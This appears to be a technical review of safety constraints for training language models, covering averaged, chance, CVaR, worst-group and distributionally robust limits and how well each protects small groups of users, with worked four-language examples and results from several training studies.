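A CVaR limit of 2% over the worst 1% gives D the same guarantee as the previous section's 0.02% limit on the average, but it allows an overall rate of up to 2% if the harm is evenly spread.

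### Choosing α and the unit

For this to work, α must not exceed the share of the smallest group the developer wants to protect, and that share may be unknown. Li and colleagues suggest estimating it with randomised response, a survey method in which each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the person tosses again and says "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. If b is the fraction of "yes" answers, the group's share is about 2b − 1/2. Nobody learns who belongs to the group, but the coins add a lot of noise. With 10,000 participants and a true share of 1%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, almost as large as the share.

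The guarantee also covers arbitrary groups, such as the hundred hardest prompts in a test. Suppose all the harm in the four languages came from a few prompts that always drew a harmful answer. Each language's harm rate could be the same as before, but CVaR over the worst 1% of prompts would be 100%, because 1.98% of prompts would be of this kind. To avoid such overcaution, Duchi and colleagues propose measuring the worst case only over the attribute of interest, such as location. Averaging harm within each language first would bring CVaR at 5% back to 16%, but the developer would then need to know each prompt's language.

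CVaR also depends on whether the cases are prompts or single responses. If each response is its own case and costs 0 or 1, the worst 5% of responses in the example contain all the harmful ones, which are 1.98% of the total, so CVaR is 1.98/5 = 39.6%. Until it reaches 100%, CVaR over such 0-or-1 costs is the average divided by α, so a limit on it is an averaged constraint with a different threshold. Duchi and colleagues similarly note that, in training, a worst-case limit on right-or-wrong costs can give extra weight to every mistake. They show that the worst case over single outcomes is never lower than the worst case over prompts' average costs, and they consider the single-outcome version too conservative for their purpose.

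*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR at a different point. It takes the worst fraction of answers to each prompt, measured by reward instead of cost, and averages the result over all prompts. This targets rare bad answers, but averaging over prompts dilutes small groups again. With yes/no costs and α at 5%, the worst 5% of answers are entirely harmful for any prompt with a harm rate of 5% or more. At a 40% harm rate, D's prompts would already contribute their maximum of one percentage point to an overall figure of 27.6%, so raising D's rate to 100% would not change that figure. The paper's graded rewards make the effect less abrupt, but a group with 1% of the prompts still has only 1% of the weight.

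If costs can be negative, safe answers can also cancel out unsafe ones inside the tail. Suppose a group with 1% of the answers gets only unsafe ones, each costing +5, and everyone else's answers cost −10. The worst 5% then include four safe answers for each unsafe one, so CVaR is −7, which satisfies a limit of zero. The bound is still correct for groups with a share of at least 5%, but it doesn't protect the smaller group. Setting negative costs to zero first prevents this cancellation and raises CVaR to +1, above the limit.

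All of these guarantees apply to measured cost. If the cost model detects only a quarter of the harm in D, the language's measured rate is 10%, the same as C's, and CVaR over the worst 1% falls from 40% to 10%. A cost model can also overstate harm. Pandit and colleagues found that a scorer marked some plain refusals as unsafe. Such errors can fill the tail with harmless answers, and a CVaR limit depends only on that tail.

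### Replacing the count in training

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each in a direction chosen to reduce the quantity being minimized. A count of violations rarely provides such a direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually moves no case across the threshold and the count stays the same.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a smoother function that is never below it. In their experiments this is a ramp:

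max(0, 1 + (C − τ)/t).

The number t sets how gradual the ramp is. A case at the threshold scores 1, a case t or more below it scores 0, and a case above it scores more than 1. Every violation therefore counts at least as much as it did in the original count, so if the average score is at most δ, the fraction of violations is too. At each step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would raise this average too fast and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents it.

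In the main experiments, τ and t are both 0.1, so the ramp reduces to max(0, C)/0.1. An average score of at most 0.05 then means that the average damage, counting improvements as zero, is at most 0.005. The chance constraint has become an averaged constraint in which improvements on some examples cannot offset damage on others. By Markov's inequality, this guarantees that at most 5% of examples lose more than 0.1. At these settings, the correction gives every damaged example the same weight, although the paper describes it as emphasising examples near or above the threshold.

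Unlike the original count, this stricter limit bounds the average damage to a group. The bound is 0.1 for a group with 5% of the safety examples and 0.5 for a group with 1%. The smaller group's safe answers could still become about 39% less probable than before.

The paper also describes replacing the ramp with an exponential, which gives severe damage much more weight. With matching steepness, an example 0.5 above the threshold scores 6 on the ramp and about 148 on the exponential, so a few badly damaged examples could use up the whole allowance.

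Nemirovski and Shapiro explain that, among convex functions of this type, the ramp is closest to the yes/no count, and that choosing the best value of t turns the condition into "CVaR over the worst δ is at most τ". A limit on CVaR therefore implies the chance constraint, but the reverse is false. In the four-language example, fewer than 5% of prompts have a harm rate above 10%, but the average harm rate over the worst 5% is 16%.

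Engineers often regard that gap as waste. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that the CVaR version is often overly conservative in practice and gives noticeably worse solutions than methods that keep the yes/no count. For a small group, the extra strictness is useful because it limits severity. CVaR's main computational advantage is that it can make a problem convex, so that an optimiser can reliably find the best solution. But this requires costs that are convex in the quantities being chosen, and a neural network's costs are not convex in its weights, so the advantage does not extend to language models.

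CVaR is also hard to estimate from small batches. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees* warns that a CVaR estimated from a sample may not be a safe substitute for the chance constraint. In a batch of 100 prompts, the worst 1% is a single prompt, and more than a third of such batches would contain no prompt in D. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling noise can cause training to violate their limit, and suggest a safety margin to reduce this risk.

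### The same costs on different people

Suppose 1% of the prompts in the example, previously counted in A, are in a fifth language, E, with a harm rate of 1%. Now swap the rates of D and E, so that E has 40% and D has 1%. The harm rate for speakers of E rises fortyfold, but the average, the fraction of prompts above any threshold, every quantile and CVaR at every level stay the same. The swap therefore doesn't affect whether any of the limits in this section is met.

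These limits depend only on how many cases have each cost, a property called law invariance. In their paper on stochastic dominance, Chittepu and colleagues describe a family of such measures, which are weighted averages of the cost quantiles that give higher costs at least as much weight as lower ones. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction α gives CVaR. A developer can use the weights to set how much the worst cases matter, but whatever the weights, the measure doesn't depend on who bears the costs.

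When each case is a single response, chance constraints and CVaR are even less sensitive to where the harm falls. Out of 10,000 responses, the 198 harmful ones could include all 100 responses in D or none of them, and the violation count and CVaR would be the same. CVaR over prompts' harm rates does protect whichever group of a given size is worst off. But a developer who wants a stricter limit for children, or for people in a crisis, can't express it through the distribution of costs.

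Even a requirement that the whole distribution improve would not protect every group. Chittepu and colleagues aim for first-order stochastic dominance, under which the trained model's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any quantile. Suppose training moves D's rate of harmful answers from 40% to 1% and E's from 1% to 39%. Ranked from lowest to highest, the groups' rates are the same as before except that the highest has fallen from 40% to 39%. The new distribution therefore meets the requirement, although E's speakers now get 39 times as many harmful answers.

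The condition used in training is weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements over all quantiles, counting those that get worse as zero, and requires the total to reach a minimum. Large improvements in ordinary cases could therefore satisfy it even if the worst cases deteriorated, and the paper notes that the total does not certify dominance. Penalizing quantiles that get worse would close that gap but still allow the swap between D and E. To prevent the swap, a limit has to refer to the groups themselves.

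## What worst-group and distributionally robust limits guarantee

Under a worst-group constraint, the developer lists the groups, and the average cost over each group's prompts must be at or below d. With d at 2%, the four-language model fails, because C is at 10% and D at 40%. The share p doesn't appear in the condition, so D gets the same protection as A. The developer can also set different limits for different groups, such as 0.5% for children and 2% for everyone else.

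### One multiplier per group

Training under this constraint uses one multiplier per group. The multiplier for group D rises while the average cost in D is above the limit, and it affects only answers to prompts in D.

In the earlier two-group example, an averaged limit of 2.4% gave everyone a multiplier of 2 and left harm rates of 1.5% in the larger group and 20% in the smaller one. A worst-group limit of 2.4% gives the groups multipliers of about 1.5 and 4.3, and both end at 2.4%. The overall average is unchanged, so the model gives as many harmful answers as before, and the larger group ends up slightly worse off. The policy also earns less reward or moves further from the starting model, because the single multiplier already gave the best policy with that average.

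All this assumes the policy can tell the groups apart. It can for languages, but a prompt often contains no sign of the writer's age. Children and adults who type the same words then get the same answers, so the policy can meet a stricter limit for children only by being stricter with everyone who might have written the prompt.

The best-known training method for worst-group performance is Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. It minimises the worst group's average loss instead of capping it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, keep a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and repeat four steps:

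1. Draw a training example from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose the four languages start with weights of 25% each, the step size is 1, and the harm rates serve as losses. After one round of updates, one for each language, D's weight is about 32%. If the harm rates didn't change, it would reach about 92% after ten rounds. In real training, D's harm rate should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group directly at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that their gradual version converges for convex losses, a condition neural networks don't meet.

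Low loss on a group's training examples doesn't guarantee low loss for its future users. In one experiment, models learned to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With standard settings, Group DRO classified every group's training images perfectly but got only 41.1% of the worst group's test images right, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stops the model from memorising its examples, raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

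Small groups are the most prone to this problem because a model can memorise a few examples more easily than many. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add to each group's training loss a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the group. In a bird-recognition task whose smallest group had 56 examples, the margin raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. A developer with a worst-group constraint could similarly set a lower limit on training loss for small groups.

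### The costs of a list

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A program can usually identify a prompt's language, but people have to assign other labels, and collecting some is restricted. For example, Duchi and colleagues note that US lenders may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

Groups that aren't on the list get no protection of their own. If the developer listed only A, B and C, the model could answer every prompt in D harmfully and still pass. A catch-all group called "other languages" would help only a little, because its own average could still hide harm to a small language.

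A single group can also make the problem infeasible. Suppose the limit is an average cost score of zero, and the cost model scores every Zulu answer above zero, including plain refusals. No policy can then meet the Zulu limit. The Zulu multiplier keeps rising, and because all languages share the network's weights, the growing penalty can damage answers in other languages. Group DRO avoids infeasibility because it has no fixed limit to meet. But if one group's harm rate can't go below 5%, the other groups' rates could rise to 5% without raising the worst-group rate.

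Finally, combining categories greatly increases the number of groups. Ten languages, 16 communities and five types of harm make 31 groups if the developer lists them separately, but 800 if each combination is a group. To be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of a group's prompts exceed a threshold, a developer needs to test at least 459 prompts from that group and find none that exceed it. (The previous section's figure of 528 came from a two-sided interval, which is stricter.) Testing every combination this way would take 367,200 prompts.

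### Harm in the intersections

The shorter list can leave a whole combination unprotected. Suppose the 800 combinations are equally common, and each language, community and type of harm separately meets a limit of 2%. One combination could still get only harmful answers. It makes up one-fiftieth of its community's prompts, so it adds exactly 2 percentage points to that community's average, and less to the averages for its language and type of harm.

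Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a simple case of this kind. A population is half black and half white, and half of each race is male and half female. A classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women, and to all of them. Men and women each get positive results half the time, and so do black and white people, yet black women never get one. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a later study by Kearns and co-authors found that common fairness methods often satisfy their constraints on single attributes but substantially violate them for groups defined by combinations of attributes.

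A developer can't require the limit to hold for every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a group, and its error rate is 100%. They therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define from listed attributes, such as "women over 60 who speak Hausa". With d yes-or-no attributes, there are about 2^d such groups, so checking each one soon becomes impractical.

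The method is a game between two algorithms. A Learner proposes a classifier, an Auditor searches for the subgroup it treats most unequally, and the Learner revises the classifier in response. In the worst case, the Auditor's task is as hard as a standard learning problem with no known efficient solution, but ordinary learning methods often do well at it in practice. On a dataset with 18 protected attributes, the method found classifiers that had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups and were still accurate enough to be useful. However, an Auditor that relies on ordinary learning methods can miss violations, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

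Kearns and colleagues also multiply each violation by the subgroup's share, which keeps the amount of data needed manageable. But a tolerance of 2% then allows a subgroup with a share of 5% to differ from the overall rate by up to 40 percentage points, which is the d/p ceiling again. Searching over intersections finds groups the developer didn't think to list, but this weighting gives small ones little protection.

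### Limits that hold for many prompt distributions

Under a worst-group constraint, the limit also holds for any mix of the groups, not only the developer's. If the rate in each of the four languages is at most 2%, the rate in any mixture of them is too. A distributionally robust constraint extends this idea by requiring the limit to hold for every prompt distribution in an ambiguity set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines a common type of set by a reference distribution, a measure of distance and a radius r. Here the reference is the developer's prompt distribution, and the set contains every distribution within distance r of it.

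Three common measures of distance depend on the ratio of each prompt's new frequency to its old one.

- A density-ratio set allows no ratio above 1/α. The worst average over this set is CVaR at level α.
- A chi-square set limits the average of (ratio − 1)² to r.
- A KL set, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, limits the average of ratio × log(ratio) to r.

These averages use the old frequencies. Now suppose the new distribution consists entirely of one group with share p. Each of that group's prompts becomes 1/p times as frequent, and all other prompts disappear. The chi-square distance is then

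p × (1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) × (0 − 1)² = 1/p − 1,

and the KL distance is p × (1/p) × log(1/p) = log(1/p). A group with 5% of the prompts lies at a chi-square distance of 19 and a KL distance of about 3.0. For a group with 1%, the distances are 99 and about 4.6. Any set with a radius at least this large contains the group's own distribution, so the group's average cost can't exceed the limit. As with CVaR, the developer doesn't have to know which group it is.

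Sets that protect every group of 5% or more can still differ in how much they protect smaller groups. The table below uses each prompt's harm rate as its cost. It shows the example model's worst average over each set, and the highest harm rate D could have if that worst average were limited to 2%.

| Ambiguity set | Worst average for the example model | Highest rate in D under a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
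| Density ratio of at most 20 | 16% | 10% |
| Chi-square, radius 19 | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| KL, radius log 20 | 31% | 2.6% |

The chi-square figure comes from a distribution with about 0.4% of its prompts in A, 14% in B, 46% in C and 40% in D. Prompts in D are 40 times as frequent as in the developer's distribution, twice what the density-ratio set allows, but the chi-square set allows increases this large only for a small share of prompts. At these radii, each set in the table contains the one above it, so the limit becomes stricter from top to bottom. It also becomes more sensitive to a few prompts with very high cost, whether or not they come from a real group.

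### Groups without any prompts

None of these three sets can include a group whose share is zero, because they only change the frequencies of prompts already in the distribution, and multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero. Consistent with this, 1/p − 1 and log(1/p) both grow without limit as p approaches zero. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) states more generally that chi-square and KL sets exclude every distribution that puts weight where the reference distribution has none.

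A Wasserstein set can include prompts that are absent from the reference data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each fraction of prompts moved is multiplied by the distance it moves. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls the ability to go beyond the reference data the crucial advantage over divergences such as chi-square and KL. Awasthi, Jung and Morgenstern (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Data Join*, explain that divergence sets only reweight the data and ignore how close one data point is to another.

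Suppose the developer of the four-language model has no Hausa prompts in its data, and the model would answer 90% of Hausa prompts harmfully. Let the distance between two prompts be 1 if they are in different languages and 0 otherwise. A Wasserstein radius of 0.05 then allows 5% of the prompts to move from language A to Hausa, which raises the average rate of harmful answers from 1.98% to 6.4%. The model now fails a 2% limit because of a language absent from the data.

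The protection is weak, though. If Hausa were the only language with harmful answers, its harm rate could be as high as 40% under this limit, the same as under an averaged constraint if Hausa had a 5% share. To hold Hausa to 2%, the developer would need a radius of 1, which would include every possible mix of languages. If the distance placed translations close together, a smaller radius would cover Hausa, so who gets protection depends on the choice of distance. Someone also has to obtain or generate Hausa prompts, and the cost model has to score the answers correctly.

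A Wasserstein radius has no fixed relation to the share of the data made up by a group already in it. Duchi and colleagues say that robust methods based on Wasserstein balls give no guarantee for subpopulations, because these methods protect against other kinds of change, such as adversarial attacks.

### Protecting groups without labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a chi-square set to protect groups that the developer can't identify. It studies services that retrain on their users' data. If a model serves a minority badly, some of its members leave, so the next model trains on less of their data and may serve them even worse. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training, one had almost vanished from the data.

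The same feedback could weaken an averaged safety constraint if the developer kept updating the prompt distribution from actual use. Under a limit of 2%, a group's ceiling would rise from 40% to 100% if its share of prompts fell from 5% to 2%.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that minimising the worst average over a large enough chi-square set bounds the loss of every group above a chosen size. They set the radius for a group with share p at (1/p − 1)². For a 5% group this gives 361, although a radius of 19 is enough. With a radius of 361, the set would include a distribution made up only of D, and the example model's worst average would be 40% instead of 20.7%. The larger radius keeps the guarantee but can make training far more cautious than the group size requires.

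They also tested the idea on people, using autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English with either the usual average loss or the robust one. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user groups would change over time. For the minority group, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group's figures fell slightly. The workers' comments suggested that they cared more about correct completion of slang than of common words, so part of the gain may be specific to this task.

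The paper describes its method as unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or criminal justice, because the worst-off cases the method finds may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination. The paper also acknowledges that corrupted examples with high loss can look just like a minority.

### Noise that looks like a minority

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this second worry is a practical problem. On a dataset for predicting reoffending, training with CVaR or a chi-square set was unstable and gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, even for the worst-off group. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 records that ordinary models fitted worst, the robust methods became stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but the robust methods got much worse. A robust safety limit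 would be vulnerable to the same problem whenever a cost model marks harmless answers as very harmful.

Their remedy is to ignore the small fraction ε of cases with the highest loss at each step and apply the robust method to the rest. In the hair-colour task, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4%, and trimming raised it to 72.2%. In a toxic-comment recognition task, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% with ordinary training, 63.9% with CVaR and 68.0% with the trimmed version.

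But trimming can remove the people the limit should protect. In the four-language example, the worst 1% of prompts are exactly those in D. If the developer discards them as suspected noise, CVaR over the worst 5% of the remaining prompts is 10%, and it stays at 10% even if every answer in D becomes harmful. Zhai and colleagues prove a bound for small groups despite trimming, but when ε and D's share are both 1%, the bound for this model is more than 140%, so it rules nothing out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that their algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a simple average from contaminated data.

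Averaging is a better way to separate real disadvantage from noise. Duchi and colleagues look for groups with high expected loss and disregard single cases that had a high loss by chance. They estimate expected loss by assuming that it is similar for similar cases. In another experiment on reoffending, they divided people in seven ways, for example by age or race, and measured the error on the worse-off side of each division. Compared with ordinary training, CVaR over single outcomes raised this error by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Their own method, at its better setting, lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points in six divisions and raised it by 0.4 points in the seventh.

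Language models make this averaging easier because a developer can sample many answers to the same prompt and measure how often they are harmful. This removes the randomness of single answers, but it doesn't correct a cost model that makes the same mistake every time.

Li and colleagues question whether examples should get more weight because their loss is high. They instead give an example more weight if training on it would also reduce the loss of the worst-off cases, and they use the same information to detect outliers. A mislabelled example may have a very high loss, yet training on it may do little to improve results on other examples.

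Even methods that train without group labels usually need some for tuning. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found that CVaR's worst-group accuracy in the hair-colour task fell from 64.4% to 36.1% when they chose its settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Their own method trains one model, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. It reached 81.1% without group labels in the training data, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO, which had them. Their method also needed group labels for tuning, but in the bird task 119 labelled images were enough to keep worst-group accuracy at about 87%.

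The tuned settings may also differ from those the guarantee requires. In Zhai and colleagues' hair-colour experiment, the trimmed methods worked best with α at 0.25, although the smallest group's share was about 0.008. At that setting, the proof that CVaR bounds every group's average no longer covers the smallest group. Any protection that group gets has to be measured, which again requires labels.

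### The limits compared

The following table assumes that costs lie between 0 and 1, that each prompt counts as one case, and that the cost model is accurate. In every row, the developer also chooses the prompts, the cost model and the limit d, except that the chance constraint row does not include the choice of d.

| Limit | Guarantee for a group with share p | Data needed | Further choices |
|---|---|---|---|
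| Average | Average cost of at most d/p; none if p is at or below d | Prompts and cost scores | None |
| Chance constraint | At most a fraction δ/p of its prompts exceed τ; none if p is at or below δ | Several answers per prompt, to estimate its cost | Threshold τ and fraction δ |
| CVaR, or density-ratio set | At most d if p is at least α; otherwise dα/p | Several answers per prompt | Tail fraction α |
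| Chi-square set | At most d if p is at least 1/(1 + r); a weaker ceiling below that | Several answers per prompt | Radius r |
| KL set | At most d if p is at least e^(−r); a weaker ceiling below that | Several answers per prompt | Radius r |
| Wasserstein set | Depends on distance rather than share; can reach a group with no prompts | Prompts from outside the distribution, with cost scores | Distance between prompts, and radius r |
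| Worst-group | At most d for every listed group, whatever its share; none for unlisted groups | Group labels, and enough prompts from each group | List of groups, and whether to include intersections |

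## Training experiments with stricter limits

The guarantees in that table hold only if the trained model meets its limit. Training usually enforces only an approximation of that limit, so experiments are needed to measure how much harm remains. Five studies trained language models with stricter limits or tail-focused objectives, and a sixth trained simulated robots. The language-model studies mostly found less harm overall, but their main results don't show which groups experience the remaining harm.

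### Penalising only the unsafe answers

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization, starts from the requirement that every answer have a cost C of at most zero, which Dai and colleagues gave up. Peng and colleagues restate it as a requirement that the average of max(C, 0) be zero. The two requirements are equivalent because numbers that are never negative can average zero only if all of them are zero.

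In each training step, the method scores a batch of answers and splits it by cost. Answers with a cost at or below zero affect only helpfulness training. For the rest, training weighs reward against cost, and λ sets the weight of the cost. The method then raises λ in proportion to the batch's average positive cost. Safe RLHF lowers its multiplier when the average cost is under the limit, but here λ never falls, so progress in one group can't weaken a penalty that already applies to another.

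If λ could grow without limit, any remaining violation would eventually outweigh all reward. Peng and colleagues cap λ at 15 for one model and 80 for the other because rapid growth makes training hard to control. With a cap, the method maximises reward minus a fixed multiple of the average violation, so a group with 1% of the prompts still has only 1% of the weight in that average.

The researchers compared their method with Safe RLHF and with the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. The cost model scored answers to prompts from the Safe RLHF test set. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, judged answers to a smaller sample of those prompts and to prompts from four other sets.

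| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | Stepwise method | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | Rectified Policy Optimization | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
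| | Stepwise method | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | Rectified Policy Optimization | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and the new method reached similar average costs, but 9.4% of answers were unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with the new method. The new method also raised the average reward, which measures helpfulness, by 1.01 over the starting model, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

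The cost model's ratings are generous here because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4o's ratings are much lower partly because most of its prompts came from other datasets. On the 100 prompts it judged from the Safe RLHF test set, it rated 94% of the new method's answers safe, close to the cost model's 96%, so the fall to 72% comes mainly from unfamiliar prompts. GPT-4o rated 81% of Safe RLHF's answers safe on those same 100 prompts, so the choice of judge matters more for Safe RLHF.

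A separate experiment tested cancellation directly, using the earlier case in which Alpaca-7B met the limit on average cost although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Peng and colleagues trained the model five times with Safe RLHF and five times with the new method. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with a few out of 128 with the new method. The model had met Safe RLHF's limit before training began, so the limit put little pressure on training to remove the remaining harm.

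### Training on the highest costs

Another option is to give the highest costs extra weight. Chittepu and colleagues do this in their work on first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that no quantile of the trained model's cost be higher than the same quantile of the starting model's. This amounts to a chance constraint at every threshold τ, because the trained model's cost can exceed τ no more often than the starting model's does.

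Training enforces only the weaker condition described earlier, a minimum total improvement over the starting model. The researchers set the minimum at 10. The starting model's average cost was about zero, so they set Safe RLHF's limit on average cost at −10 to match. They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings of the quantiles.

According to the cost model, 55% of the starting model's answers and 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe. With equal weights on all quantiles, the new method reached 92%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. A weighting concentrated around the 90th percentile did worse, at 88%. Three weightings that rise steeply towards the highest costs reached about 96%, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth of costs, as CVaR does, gave 97%. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method consistently beats the baselines, but two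 of the seven weightings did not beat Safe RLHF. The gain seems to come from emphasizing the highest costs rather than from comparing whole distributions.

The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost over the worst tenth. A developer who looked only at the average would have picked Safe RLHF, despite its higher cost over the worst tenth. The CVaR version's answers won less often than Safe RLHF's in the reward model's helpfulness comparisons.

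The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. Those percentages varied by six to eight points between runs, so the difference could easily be noise. One of the steeper weightings had a larger lead, 28.0% to 19.9%.

Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the answers to each prompt, and their risk-conditioned model lets an operator choose the tail fraction α during use. One small network predicts the cutoff between tail and non-tail answers for each prompt and each α. A second uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words. They trained the model at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between.

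The comparison models, which use an earlier method with a fixed α, show how much the choice of α matters. On a task where training rewards low harm, the score is the negated cost, so higher is better. Over the worst fifth of answers, a model trained at α = 0.1, which covers only a narrow tail, scored 8.48, while one trained at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary averaging, scored 5.57. The α = 0.1 model also did better over the worst four-fifths, by 9.14 to 8.74. The single adjustable model scored 8.54 and 9.19, so making α adjustable did not lower the scores on this task.

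However, this task doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model could do well by refusing. On a different task, writing positive film reviews, the model trained at α = 0.1 again did better over the worst fifth but worse over the worst four-fifths. The main results come from Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, though the researchers also experimented with models of up to 8 billion.

An adjustable α could help operators who know who their users are. A children's education app could use a small α and a creative-writing tool a larger one. Within either service, averaging over prompts can still dilute a small group's results.

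### Limits on getting worse

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their chance constraint on three open models, which they first trained on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on a task (classifying sentiment, classifying news or solving school maths problems), using 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful questions with harmful answers. The constraint allowed at most 5% of the safety examples to lose more than 0.1 in log-probability. Afterwards, the researchers gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and counted an answer as harmful if a classifier assigned it a probability above 0.4 in any harm category.

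On Qwen-3.5-4B with the sentiment task (SST-2), the harmful-response rate was 34%, compared with 55% for fine-tuning without a defence. The closest competing method in the main comparison had a rate of 36%, a difference within the variation between runs. Another method, Antibody, had a rate of 27%, but it also replaces the initial safety training, and its model's rate was only 20% before the harmful fine-tuning began.

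A model can meet the 5% tolerance and still have a 34% harm rate because the constraint limits only how much worse the model gets. The reference model already answered 35% of the test prompts harmfully after its initial safety training. If fine-tuning changed none of its answers, no safety example would lose probability, so there would be no violations and the harm rate would stay at 35%.

For the other models, the initial training on safe answers raised the harm rate, from 43% to 55% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning on the sentiment task under the constraint, the rates were 54% and 78%, so the method preserved the reference models' unsafe behaviour.

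Such a limit would also preserve existing inequality. If a reference model gives harmful answers to 1% of English prompts and 40% of Zulu prompts, a fine-tuned model with the same rates would pass. Stochastic dominance has the same weakness because it also compares the trained model with a reference.

The tolerance had little visible effect on the harm rate. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied it on the sentiment task, tolerances of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% gave harm rates of 31%, 32%, 30% and 31%. They take this to mean that the method is robust to its settings. It also means that a developer couldn't use the tolerance to set the harm rate.

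The constraint also did not always prevent harm from rising. When the researchers applied it to the safer model that Antibody's initial training produces, the harm rate on the sentiment task rose from 20% to 38%. They suggest that the probability of stored safe answers misses part of what made that model safe, and that the threshold probably needed to be tighter.

On the maths task, the constraint reduced harmful answers but also prevented most of the accuracy gain. Undefended fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy from 17% to 63%, but 64% of its answers on the safety test were harmful. With the constraint, accuracy reached 27% and the harm rate was 36%. Two rival methods had similar harm rates but accuracy of only about 14%, so the constraint gave a better compromise.

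These experiments don't isolate the benefit of a chance constraint over an averaged one. The competing methods use quite different defences, and no run changes only the chance constraint to an average. At the main settings, the chance constraint is itself a limit on average damage, as noted earlier.

### A lower average as the alternative

An ordinary average with a lower threshold might achieve some of the gains from stricter limits. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, they set the threshold at zero, and the model finished with an average cost of −6.92 and 23% of its answers unsafe. The threshold was far too loose to force further improvement. They didn't try a lower one, such as −12, which would have shown how much of their own method's advantage came from ignoring negative costs.

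The high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF, is close to that missing comparison. It still limits the average, but during training it requires

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit.

The added term sets the training target below the limit so that the model is likely to pass the held-out safety test. K depends on the required confidence, the batch size and the number of test prompts. With 90% confidence, 4,000 test prompts and an assumed batch size of 64, the formula gives a K of about 0.69, so the average has to be about 0.69 standard deviations below the limit. Passing the held-out test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

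The condition includes the standard deviation, so training also favors a smaller spread of costs. In theory, this gives only weak protection against bad answers, because Cantelli's inequality, which bounds a tail using the average and the standard deviation, allows up to 68% of answers to exceed the limit when K is 0.69. In practice, the cost model rated between 97% and 99% of answers safe across three models.

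For Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was 97% to 98%, about the same as the 97% that the CVaR version of the dominance method reached from the same base model. The comparison is rough because the studies used separate training runs and their cost models may set zero at different points. Still, it provides no evidence that a tail limit removes more harm than an averaged limit with a generous margin.

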